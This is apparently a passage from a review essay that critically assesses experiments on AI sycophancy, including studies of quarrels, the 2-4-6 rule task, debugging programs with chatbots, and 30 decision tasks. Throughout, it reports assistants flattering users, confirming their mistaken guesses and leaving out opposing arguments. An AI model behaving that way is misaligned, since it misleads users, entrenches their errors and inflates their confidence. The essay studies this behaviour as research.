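Style did affect what participants thought of the assistant. The table shows how much higher they rated the approving assistant than the condemning one. Each friendly-style figure is the plain-style figure plus the interaction effect of verdict and style. The trust scale runs from 0 to 7, and the other scales run from 1 to 7.

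| | Imagined quarrel, plain style | Imagined quarrel, friendly style | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using it again | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Quality of the response | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | 0.61 | −0.02 | 0.45 |

People clearly preferred the approving reply to the condemning one when both were written in a plain style. Most of that preference disappeared when the style was friendly, and people then had as much moral trust in the condemning reply as in the approving one. This suggests that an assistant could criticise users without losing their trust if it did so warmly. The evidence is thin, though. The interaction between verdict and style was significant only for moral trust and likelihood of using the assistant again, and the interval for the second of these just reached zero. In the live chat, both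 assistants had instructions to be empathic, yet the approving one scored higher on every measure.

These ratings show that people would rather hear "you were right" than "you were wrong" from an assistant that would have said the same to anybody. They are often cited as evidence that people like sycophancy even though it is bad for them, but the condemning assistant deserved little trust. It told participants they were wrong regardless of what they said, and in many of their conflicts a fair listener would have seen both sides. Testing whether people also prefer approval to balanced advice would require comparing the approving assistant with a balanced one.

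The findings on objectivity call for the same caution. Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) states that participants considered both assistants equally objective, and infers that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. Participants also failed to notice that the condemning assistant was biased against them. One would expect equal ratings from people who cannot find out how an assistant treats anyone else.

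In the experiment with human and AI labels, participants who saw the AI as more objective were also more strongly affected by sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues made this point in a published reply to a critic, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. They take it as evidence that sycophancy is more harmful when the AI appears objective. But participants were not randomly assigned to see the AI as objective, and the influence could run the other way, since people convinced by a reply are likely to call it fair.

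### Approval compared with condemnation

The main weakness of all three experiments is the comparison. In the live chat, the condemning assistant had hidden instructions to view the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral assistant and no group without a chat, and participants rated how right they felt only after the chat. The difference of 1.03 points could therefore come from approval, condemnation or both.

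The average ratings, 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after condemnation, fit two explanations equally well. If participants would have rated themselves at 5.0 without talking to anyone, approval raised the rating by 0.2 and condemnation lowered it by 0.8. If they would have rated themselves at 4.4, approval raised it by 0.8 and condemnation lowered it by 0.2.

The experiments measure what changes when an assistant that takes the user's side is replaced by one that takes the other side. This comparison has some practical value because the approving version behaved much like the default GPT-4o and GPT-5. But the experiments cannot show that people who ask such a chatbot about a quarrel end up more self-righteous than if they had asked nobody.

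Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people can read neutral replies as approval. If a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the assistant offers suggestions without questioning X, it has in effect accepted X. An assistant can also express approval in detached language that someone skimming could take for analysis. Stanford Report describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

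The concern that people read neutral replies as approval is reasonable, but a neutral group could have tested it. If the concern is right, that group should have felt about as justified as the group that received approval, which would have been an important result. The concern does not apply to a group that had no chat, or to a rating taken before the chat, because neither involves a reply that participants could misread. Either would have shown how much each of the two chat groups contributed to the difference between them.

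### A comparison with a neutral assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues, including Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who also co-wrote the *Science* article, later made the missing comparison in a preregistered experiment. The 1,099 participants each had one conversation involving a conflict, and the researchers compared the effects of a sycophantic and a neutral version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or reduce their perspective-taking (considering how the situation looks to someone else).

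In the team's three-week experiment, users of the sycophantic assistant became less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one. The team ran the study to explain this difference. The result counts against one possible explanation, that the sycophantic assistant had turned users against the people they had quarrelled with.

Cheng and colleagues found that the approving assistant rarely mentioned the other person's point of view, and explained their results by suggesting that it narrowed users' attention to themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues designed their neutral assistant to present several perspectives. If hearing about other perspectives makes people consider them, its users should have done more perspective-taking than users of the sycophantic version, but they did not. Perhaps a sentence about the other person's feelings has little effect unless the assistant also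 says that the user was at fault.

The sample was large enough to make the null result informative. If the researchers split it evenly between the two assistants, the 95% interval for Cohen's d would extend only about 0.12 either side of the estimate. The intervals that Cheng and colleagues report for their live chat imply a d of about 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.25 for willingness to repair. The study would very likely have detected effects of that size on blame or perspective-taking.

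However, the two teams measured different outcomes. After an approving chat, the person who went to an ex's art show without telling their partner might feel surer that they had done nothing wrong, but still find their partner's hurt understandable and not blame their partner for it. Their sense of being in the right would then rise without any change in blame or perspective-taking. They might also become less willing to apologise, even if they thought no worse of their partner. So the null result does not contradict the earlier findings, and a sycophantic assistant might still differ from a neutral one on the outcomes Cheng and colleagues measured.

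Alternatively, participants may have taken the neutral assistant's replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues feared, so that both groups in effect received the same treatment. Other results from Ibrahim and colleagues make this less likely. In a separate experiment with 391 people, those who talked to the sycophantic assistant rated it much higher for validating them and recognizing their strengths than those who talked to the neutral assistant rated theirs (d = 0.73). People seem to be able to tell the two apart, although a neutral reply may still imply some approval.

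Together, the two sets of results make it more likely that condemnation produced a good part of the difference in the live chat. Confirming this would require repeating the live chat experiment with a neutral assistant and a no-chat control added, and asking the same questions about rightness and repair. If the neutral group scored close to the approved group, the missing criticism would matter more than the praise. Removing compliments from an assistant would then do little for its users' relationships, and developers would have to train it to tell users when they are at fault.

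### The correction and the published exchange

*Science* published a correction to the article on 10 April 2026, about two weeks after it appeared, so anyone quoting its figures should use the corrected version. On 16 July, the journal printed a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University and a response from Cheng and colleagues. Simanaitis quotes both at length.

The researchers compared AI replies with popular Reddit comments and advice from professional columnists. Meng's main objection is that these human responses may not resemble advice in ordinary life, where people often flatter each other too. A friend who heard about the pregnancy announcement might well have taken the expectant father's side.

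Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard is ideal, because people use the same assistant as adviser, editor and neutral judge. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often want an outside opinion. They leave open whether friends and relatives would have been closer to the AI or further from it.

The objection applies mainly to the survey of models, whose headline figure depends on which humans the models are compared with. It also applies to the imagined quarrels, which the researchers chose using a Reddit verdict. It doesn't apply to the live chat, where both groups talked to an AI and no human verdict was involved. The lack of a neutral group is a much more serious problem there.

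Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and attract fewer users. In their response, Cheng and colleagues point to the experiment on style, in which friendliness did not explain the effect on judgments. In that experiment, condemning replies in the friendly style lowered trust in the assistant only slightly, so a developer may be able to make an assistant less sycophantic while keeping it friendly.

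### What a crowd's verdict and a stated intention can establish

The experiments with imagined quarrels used four stories, each based on a post whose top comment blamed the poster. That comment stood for the crowd's opinion, so the claim that sycophancy distorted judgment in these experiments depends on the crowd having been right.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. In one story, a 15-year-old girl tells her mother's relatives that the aunt she lives with "actually raised" her. Her mother wants an apology, but her father and aunt tell her she has nothing to apologise for. The top comment sided with the mother. In another story, a wealthy woman gives her cousin's 14-year-old daughter a Cartier ring and a designer handbag, the same presents she bought for her own daughter, and the girl's mother is furious at being outdone. A reader who thinks either poster did nothing wrong disagrees with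 a popular opinion but has not clearly made a mistake.

The verdict can show that approval moved people away from a view that many strangers share. This matters because the other person in a quarrel may hold the same view. Someone who expects to be seen as considerate but is seen as thoughtless will handle the next conversation badly, whoever is right. But this is a claim about predicting other people's reactions, and the experiments did not measure what participants thought others would say.

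Some descriptions of the research claim more than stated intentions can support. Dan Jurafsky, the article's senior author, told Stanford Report that sycophancy was making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Those words describe lasting traits, but the participants answered a few questions about one conflict just after one conversation. In the abstract of *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Perry writes that sycophantic AI distorts "social judgments and behaviors". No one in the three experiments had the chance to apologise to a real person, so the researchers observed no such behaviour.

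The live chat also concerned past conflicts. Some participants may have apologised long before the study, and a person who has already made up with a friend could truthfully disagree that they "should apologize for what happened". Such answers would make the assistants look less influential than they are in a fresh quarrel. A study could instead recruit people during a dispute and ask them two weeks later whether they had contacted the other person.

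Being less willing to apologise is not always harmful. The live chat must have included people who had done little wrong and blamed themselves too much. Approval may have been correct for them, and the condemning assistant may have pushed them towards an apology they did not owe. The average of −0.49 points does not separate people who talk themselves out of an apology they owe from people who stop apologising for someone else's bad behaviour.

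Researchers could separate these cases better by recruiting both people in a quarrel, and they would not need a crowd to judge who was right. Each person could say what percentage of the blame was their own, before and after talking to an assistant. If the two shares added up to 90% before the chats and 60% afterwards, at least one person would have become too easy on themselves, assuming all the blame belonged to the two of them.

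## Problems that have a right answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether people who become more confident also become more accurate. They can't check this for questions such as who was to blame for a quarrel.

Sycophancy's effect on accuracy depends on how often people are right before they ask. Suppose an assistant agrees with everyone, and everyone keeps their first answer. If 90 of 100 people were right at first, a perfect adviser could have helped only the other ten, but if only ten were right, it could have helped 90. Agreement therefore does the most harm when people are usually wrong before they ask, and this initial error rate varies greatly between experiments.

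### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths set out to show that an agreeable assistant could mislead even a perfectly logical user. They treat the assistant's replies as data, such as examples or facts, and model how it selects them. An honest assistant takes its examples from the world, while a sycophantic one gives examples that would be typical if the user's guess were true.

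Suppose a bag holds either 80% red marbles and 20% blue ones, or the reverse. Early evidence has made each of 100 people 70% sure that the bag is mostly red. In the model, the probability that a person makes a guess equals their belief in it, so 70 people tell the assistant "mostly red" and 30 tell it "mostly blue". An honest assistant would draw a marble from the real bag and report its colour, but the sycophantic assistant draws from an imaginary bag that matches the user's guess. Users assume the marble is real and apply Bayes' rule, which raises their belief in "mostly red" to 90% after a red marble and lowers it to 37% after a blue one.

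| | Belief in own guess before | Average belief in own guess after |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 who said "mostly red" | 70% | 80% |
| The 30 who said "mostly blue" | 30% | 52% |

Both groups are now more confident in what they said. Yet across all 100 people, the average belief that the bag is mostly red is still 70%, whatever the bag contains.

The general proof takes a few lines. Call the early evidence *d₀*, the user's guess *h\**, and the new example *d₁*. After seeing the example, the user's belief in any hypothesis *h* is:

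p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) ÷ Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum runs over every possible hypothesis *h′*. Across all users, the sycophantic assistant produces the example *d₁* with this frequency:

Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀)

This sum equals the denominator of the first formula. The average belief is each possible belief multiplied by the frequency of the example that leads to it, added up over all possible examples. The two sums cancel in each product, leaving p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀). The probabilities of all the examples under *h* add up to one, so the average is p(h | d₀), the belief users had at the start. The same argument applies to every later round.

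As long as an individual user sticks to one guess, a sycophantic assistant keeps drawing its examples from that guess, and the user's belief in it approaches certainty. With an honest assistant, the evidence would eventually favour whichever hypothesis best predicted the real examples.

The proof assumes that people name guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 people named the likelier bag, average belief in "mostly red" would rise to 80%, even if the bag were mostly blue. The model also assumes users trust the examples. Someone who knew the marbles came from an imaginary bag would ignore them, just as Daniel should ignore an assistant that always agrees. Chandra and colleagues relaxed this assumption in their simulations of delusional spiralling.

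### The rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths tested the model on people by adapting a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to work it out by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers increasing by two" and tried 8-10-12, which fitted. The real rule was "increasing numbers", so their tests kept succeeding without exposing the mistake.

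In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, so participants saw only two more before giving their final answer. The researchers randomly assigned 557 people to one of five versions of the chatbot. The table shows what might come next for someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two.

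| Version | Instructions about the triples | Possible next triple |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-confirming | Fit both the guess and the true rule | 8-10-12 |
| Rule-disconfirming | Fit the true rule but break the guess | 2-8-14 |
| Random | Use a prepared list of random even numbers | 16-4-10 |
| Default | None beyond running the task | The model's choice |
| Agreeable | None, but validate the participant enthusiastically | The model's choice |

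A participant who becomes more confident after seeing 8-10-12 may be reasoning well from the mistaken assumption that the chatbot picks at random from the triples that fit the rule. Among the numbers from 2 to 100, only 48 triples fit the narrow rule (even numbers rising by two), while 125,000 fit the true rule (even numbers in any order, with repeats allowed). If the chatbot were picking at random, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the true one.

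The triple 2-8-14 eliminates "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps". The triple 16-4-10 eliminates both, and every other rule that requires the numbers to increase. Three different numbers in random order increase only one time in six, so random triples tend to break several wrong rules at once. This may be why random triples helped people more than triples designed to break their current guess.

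The researchers could analyse discovery of the rule for 504 people and changes in confidence for 512.

| Version | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule-disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Rule-confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default GPT-5.1 found the rule least often of the five groups, and their confidence rose almost as much as that of people who used the version built to confirm every guess. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default.

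These figures also give a rough measure of overconfidence. The random group's average fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at 57 or higher. Everyone gave the first rating after seeing the same triple, so the default group should have started at about the same level. The default group would then have finished at 62 or higher, with fewer than 6% of its answers right. The random group finished at 43 or lower, with about 30% right.

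The evidence is stronger for some of these comparisons than for others. The rule-confirming and rule-disconfirming versions differed clearly in their effect on confidence (d = 1.04), including among people who never found the rule. Their discovery rates did not differ significantly, although Batista and Griffiths had predicted a difference. The default version's rate was lower than the rule-disconfirming version's by a one-sided test (p = 0.043), but the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. The fivefold difference between the random and default versions comes from an exploratory comparison, but it is too large to put down to chance (interval 13 to 34 percentage points).

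Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and rule-confirming versions as statistically equivalent, but in comparing how often users discovered the rule, they counted any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. A version whose users found the rule three times as often as the default's would have counted as equivalent.

### Confirming examples without flattery

The rule-confirming version's choice of examples, not flattery, kept people from finding the rule. The agreeable version praised participants but had no instructions about triples, and about 12 in 100 (11.8%) found the rule with it, compared with 6 with the default. Chance could easily produce that difference. The experiment is mainly about one-sided information, and it agrees with the third political experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts mattered more than validation.

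It is also unclear why the default model gave such unhelpful triples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, that training on users' ratings may reward agreement, or that a confirming example may be the most natural continuation of the conversation. A simpler possibility is that a model asked for three even numbers writes 8-10-12 whatever the user has guessed, and so confirms the most common guess by coincidence. Researchers could test this by hiding the participant's guess from the model. If the triples stayed the same, agreement with the user would not be the cause.

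The task makes confirmation look especially harmful because the obvious guess is narrower than the true rule. If the rule had been "goes up by two", the rule-confirming version would have left most people both correct and justifiably more confident. The low discovery rates therefore show how confirming examples affect people who start with too narrow an idea, but not how often users of real assistants start that way. Real assistants can also supply facts that users lack, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results are consistent with users getting information from advice even when it is sycophantic.

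Uneven dropout is a smaller problem. The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of the random group and 1.8% of the rule-confirming group, perhaps because some people found the random triples baffling and gave up. Even if the confidence of those who left had not changed, the random group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points. If the same share had given no final answer, and all of them had failed to find the rule, the random group's discovery rate would be about 25%, still four times the default's.

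### Novices repairing faulty programs

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to ordinary work. The participants were 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, in which a program learns from data to make predictions. Each student tried to improve two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one and a low-sycophancy chatbot for the other.

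Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model compared the student's message with the list of planted errors and their solutions, and both chatbots received its notes on any misconceptions. The high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs, while the other had no further instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions. For example, a student might ask how to fix underfitting, in which a model is too simple to capture the patterns in its data. If the real fault was overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, the low-sycophancy chatbot would probably say so, and the other would help the student fix underfitting.

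The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (as good as a program with all the errors fixed). Students averaged 49% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 5% with the high-sycophancy one. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 72 points for the difference, which is clear evidence of harm but an imprecise estimate of its size.

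To track misconceptions, the students rated 12 statements about each program before and after the chat, from −100 (surely false) to 100 (surely true). The researchers reversed scores where necessary so that positive numbers always meant correct beliefs. Beliefs that had been wrong before the chat improved with the low-sycophancy chatbot but did not change significantly with the other. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between chatbots, but how firmly students leaned towards the right answers did. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their results fit better with the view that it leaves them in place.

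Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often, and asked each a similar share of questions that contained a misconception. But with the high-sycophancy chatbot, they spent 47% of their working time over-relying on unhelpful advice, versus 3% with the other. One student, who said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," took code for an irrelevant fix as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more messages trying to make it run.

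The gap between 47% and 3% exaggerates how much the students' own behaviour changed, because over-reliance was counted only when the chatbot had confirmed a mistaken idea, which the low-sycophancy chatbot rarely did. One of the two people who classified the sessions had also designed the chatbots and run the study, so expectations may have influenced the classifications. Neither problem affects the programs' scores.

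Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Another five noticed other differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed nothing. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions. Some also noticed the effects of sycophancy without recognising the cause. The students rated the chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but felt that the low-sycophancy one had given them more alternative ideas and that they had improved the program more with it.

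The experiment probably overstates the difference between ordinary products. The low-sycophancy chatbot had a list of the planted errors, which ordinary assistants lack, so it could correct mistakes better than most. The high-sycophancy chatbot also gave less accurate answers to mistaken questions, so its bad advice could have done harm even if its agreement had not. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own theories. When people in pilot sessions just asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved much alike. Outside the laboratory, users who ask open questions may avoid much of the problem.

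### When users' mistakes return as advice

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied GPT-4o without changing how agreeable it was or giving it the answers. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. The researchers scored the rankings against experts' rankings.

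On average, about two of the top six items in a participant's first ranking were not among the experts' top six. For each additional wrong item in a participant's top six, GPT-4o's advice contained about a quarter of a wrong item more on average. Final rankings were worse when the advice repeated more of the participant's errors, with a difference of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 between advice that repeated none of them and advice that repeated all of them.

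The researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, so they cannot be sure that the repeated errors caused the worse rankings. A participant who argued stubbornly for a useless item might have led the assistant to include it in its advice, but would have kept the item without that advice too. Koyuturk and colleagues add that a language model may reuse items simply because they are already in the conversation, which would look like agreement.

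Halfway through, every participant watched a video that warned about sycophancy. Some then received general tips on writing prompts, while others learned to leave their assumptions out of a question and to ask for criticism. The second training made GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the participant had. It did not detectably reduce the share of errors that GPT-4o repeated or improve the final rankings. The study had 60 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

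### Medical advice and plainly wrong advice

Most evidence on sycophancy in medicine still comes from tests without human users. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had nine models diagnose a patient played by another model, Qwen3.5-27B. In one example, the patient's belief in an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome", displaced a correct diagnosis within one turn. The test could not show whether a real patient would have believed the new diagnosis.

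In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants each read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation that agreed with their choice half the time and contradicted it the other half, regardless of what they had chosen. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so no language model was involved. When the recommendation agreed, participants changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of cases and their confidence rose by 0.96 points. When it contradicted them, they changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases and their confidence fell by only 0.09 points. Human-like and machine-like voices had about the same effect.

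Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see the uneven change in confidence as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports one's existing view. But an unbiased person could show a similar pattern. Suppose someone thinks their diagnosis is 60% likely and each of two alternatives 20%, and trusts an adviser who is four times as likely to name the right diagnosis as any particular wrong one. If the adviser agrees, their confidence should rise to 86%. If the adviser names one of the alternatives, they should switch to it with 50% confidence. Their confidence rises 26 points after agreement but falls only ten after disagreement, because they can abandon an answer that has become less likely. Participants who kept their diagnosis despite contradiction lost only 0.36 points, which fits bias better, but they may have been the people who trusted the adviser least.

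The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness because doctors had not checked the cases. With checked cases, the same design could have shown how often agreement reinforced right and wrong answers. Agreement can entrench mistakes even among experts. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. When the advice matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Time pressure weakened this effect, which they call false confirmation.

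Wrong advice can also do harm when it is unrelated to what the user thinks. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 doctors who made 736 decisions about skin conditions before and after seeing a model's answer, which was wrong for some questions. The model made the doctors more accurate overall but also led them to rely on some of its errors. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes a preregistered study in which AI help improved people's predictions even when the assistant was told to be overconfident. Neither the study of doctors nor the forecasting study varied sycophancy.

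*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, an article in The Next Web, describes an experiment with a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it, and the share of people willing to admit they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying participants for right answers raised accuracy with the AI only to 16%. Bad answers alone can therefore produce the high confidence and low accuracy that people often blame on sycophancy. To show that agreement is the cause, a study has to compare assistants that are wrong equally often but differ in whether their errors match the user's.

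## Choices across thirty decision tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the effects of sycophancy across 30 decisions that other researchers had designed for a different purpose. The experiments on political opinions, quarrels and faulty programs had each covered only a few situations, in which sycophancy seemed likely to matter. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults made ten decisions each, and they made about two thirds of those decisions after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Chatting with an ordinary, measurably sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

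The 30 tasks included estimating a tax bill, splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and saying how much a government should spend to cure a month-long illness. Seven of them have a right answer. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2024) had used the tasks to show that people who are unsure of a decision usually respond less to the facts of the problem. Advice could help a lot with that uncertainty. People with firm, well-informed views would have less to learn from a chat, so their answers might converge less.

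### From a first leaning to a choice

One task puts the participant in an anonymous group of three. Each member has $3 and secretly decides how much to pay into a shared fund, which the researchers multiply by 1.2 and split equally. For each dollar a member pays in, that member gets back 40 cents and the other two get 80 cents between them. Each member therefore earns more by keeping the money, even though the group as a whole earns more when members pay it in.

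Participants read these rules, answered two comprehension questions, and picked a leaning, either "Not contributing much" or "Contributing a significant amount". A computer then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the first, they went straight to the decision. In the other two, they first chatted with either the baseline assistant, which imitated ChatGPT, or the more sycophantic one. Each participant experienced all three conditions over the ten tasks.

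The chats began with a ready-made message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. About 14% of participants edited it before sending. Participants exchanged about nine short messages with the assistant and then chose an amount between $0 and $3. They also rated their certainty and guessed what other people had chosen. At the end of the study, the researchers drew one task at random and carried out the participant's decision, so most choices could cost or earn real money.

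Two of the published conversations show how the assistants differed. Participant 789 leaned towards contributing little. The baseline assistant agreed that holding back was tempting, but it also worked out the payoffs and suggested 40% to 50% as a middle course. The participant contributed $1.61. Participant 47, who also leaned towards contributing little, talked to the more sycophantic assistant. When the participant recalled that people had been ungenerous in the past, the assistant called that experience "a valuable guide", and the participant went on to contribute nothing.

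### What the assistants left out

The researchers' main measure of sycophancy is the share of an assistant's arguments that support the user's leaning. This share averaged 62% for the baseline assistant and 77% for the more sycophantic one. For the group fund, the researchers' list of arguments included "Others might not contribute much" and "Contributing leads to larger gains for the group as a whole". Claude Sonnet 4 identified the arguments in each chat and could add any that were missing from the list. Participant 789 received three supporting arguments and three opposing ones, a share of 50%. Participant 47 received two supporting arguments and no opposing ones, a share of 100%.

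Claude agreed with the human raters 79% of the time about whether an assistant had raised a given argument, while two human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Readers can also use the published coefficients to calculate how often each assistant raised a typical argument on the list, averaged over the two leanings.

| | Argument supports the user's leaning | Argument opposes it |
|---|---|---|
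| Baseline assistant | 40% | 26% |
| More sycophantic assistant | 45% | 15% |

The more sycophantic assistant raised slightly more supporting arguments than the baseline assistant and about two fifths fewer opposing ones. What participants wrote affected these figures, so the researchers also scored the assistants' replies to the ready-made opening messages. In those replies, the baseline assistant raised 31% of supporting and 20% of opposing arguments, and the more sycophantic one raised 42% and 8%.

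Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the baseline assistant's slant as 28.7 percentage points. This figure is the sum of two differences of about 14 points, one for each type of argument. The user's leaning therefore changed the chance that the assistant raised any particular argument by only about 14 points.

### How far apart people ended

To compare tasks with different units, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices in the no-chat group. They labelled one leaning in each task "up" and the other "down", and fitted this equation:

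Choice = α + β₀ · LeanUp + β₁ · T · LeanUp + β₂ · T · LeanDown + ε

LeanUp is 1 for people who first leaned up and 0 for everyone else, and LeanDown is the reverse. T is 1 after a chat and 0 without one, and ε is the error term. Without a chat, people leaning down choose α on average and people leaning up choose α + β₀, so the gap is β₀. After a chat, the two averages are α + β₂ and α + β₀ + β₁, so the gap is β₀ + β₁ − β₂. The chat therefore changes this gap, the divergence, by β₁ − β₂.

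| In standard deviations | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among people leaning up (β₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Shift among people leaning down (β₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in divergence (β₁ − β₂) | −0.216 | −0.033 |
| 95% interval for the change | −0.28 to −0.15 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

The gap without a chat was 1.03 standard deviations, so the baseline assistant narrowed it by about a fifth. Each side moved toward the other by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, a small shift. For the more sycophantic assistant, the interval suggests that an average increase in divergence larger than 0.04 is unlikely.

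The headline figure of −0.216 is probably too large. It includes the three two-option tasks, in which a ceiling effect means that any change of mind narrows the gap. When the researchers used certainty instead of choices for these tasks, the estimate for the baseline assistant shrank to −0.141, and the estimate for the more sycophantic one moved to −0.008. About a third of the headline effect therefore depends on how three of the 30 tasks are measured, though the convergence remains clear either way.

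The paper's text also contains a misprint. It gives the baseline assistant's effect in participants' first five tasks as −1.79 standard deviations, but the appendix table gives −0.179, which matches the sum of its components (−0.087 − 0.092). A fall of 1.79 would be larger than the whole gap between the two groups, so their order would have had to reverse. The effect in the last five tasks is −0.236.

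In an earlier version of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote that AI advice "depolarizes choices". In the November 2026 revision, they describe the choices as converging, which is more accurate because hardly any of the tasks concern politics.

### Getting advice and getting more sycophancy

Getting advice from a sycophantic assistant, rather than no advice, made people's choices converge on average. But making the assistant more sycophantic moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.183 standard deviations further apart. Something else in the baseline assistant's advice therefore outweighed the effect of its sycophancy.

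A balanced assistant might have brought people even closer together, but the experiment did not include one, so its effect can only be estimated roughly. The share of supporting arguments was 15.4 points higher with the more sycophantic assistant than with the baseline, and each point went with about 0.012 standard deviations more divergence. The researchers found a similar slope, 0.011 per point, when they compared tasks. If the relationship is linear, an assistant with a 50% share would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations, and the baseline assistant's sycophancy would have removed around two fifths of that convergence. Choices would begin to diverge at a share of about 80%. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the two assistants tested, though 80% is only slightly above the more sycophantic assistant's share.

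The two models also reacted differently to the instruction.

| Change in divergence | Baseline assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.171 | −0.118 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.261 | +0.054 |

Most of the marginal effect came from GPT-5.2. With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.2 produced at least as much convergence between people as GPT-4o did. With the sycophantic prompt, GPT-5.2 produced none, while GPT-4o still produced some. GPT-5.2 may have followed the instruction more thoroughly. If so, a small change in a developer's instructions could have a larger effect with newer models than the average across both models suggests.

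The estimate for the baseline assistant pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. The strongest sign of divergence was in a question about how much participants would pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). The researchers found no significant difference between types of task, but that is weak evidence that the types are alike. The eight moral tasks, such as giving money to a stranger, are the ones that most resemble a quarrel. The estimate for them was −0.070, with an interval from about −0.21 to 0.07, which does not establish convergence.

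### Accuracy and certainty

In the seven tasks with a right answer, people who chatted with the baseline assistant made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people with no chat, and their certainty rose by 0.16. The more sycophantic assistant raised certainty by about the same amount (0.17), but its benefit to accuracy is less clear. Errors were 0.10 standard deviations smaller in the simplest analysis and 0.04 smaller after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who used it may therefore have become surer without becoming much more accurate.

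In the other 23 tasks, certainty rose by 0.13 with the baseline assistant and by 0.20 with the more sycophantic one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The more sycophantic assistant also made people surer of their initial leaning. When people judged whether the right answer lay above or below a threshold, the gap in certainty between those leaning up and those leaning down was 0.120 standard deviations wider after a chat with the more sycophantic assistant than after no chat (95% interval 0.05 to 0.19). After a chat with the baseline assistant, the gap was slightly narrower than after no chat. The more sycophantic assistant therefore caused people's confidence to diverge, but not their choices. People who have become surer of a choice may be harder to persuade later, and a study that ends with the choice cannot detect this.

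The paper concludes that AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". The accuracy results support this for the seven tasks with right answers. For the other tasks, convergence is not obviously an improvement. A cautious saver and a keen investor should split $1,000 differently, and if an assistant nudges both towards the middle, each may end up with a portfolio that suits them less. Participants became more certain that they had made the best decision for themselves, but the assistant that gave less balanced information raised that certainty more.

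### What researchers had expected

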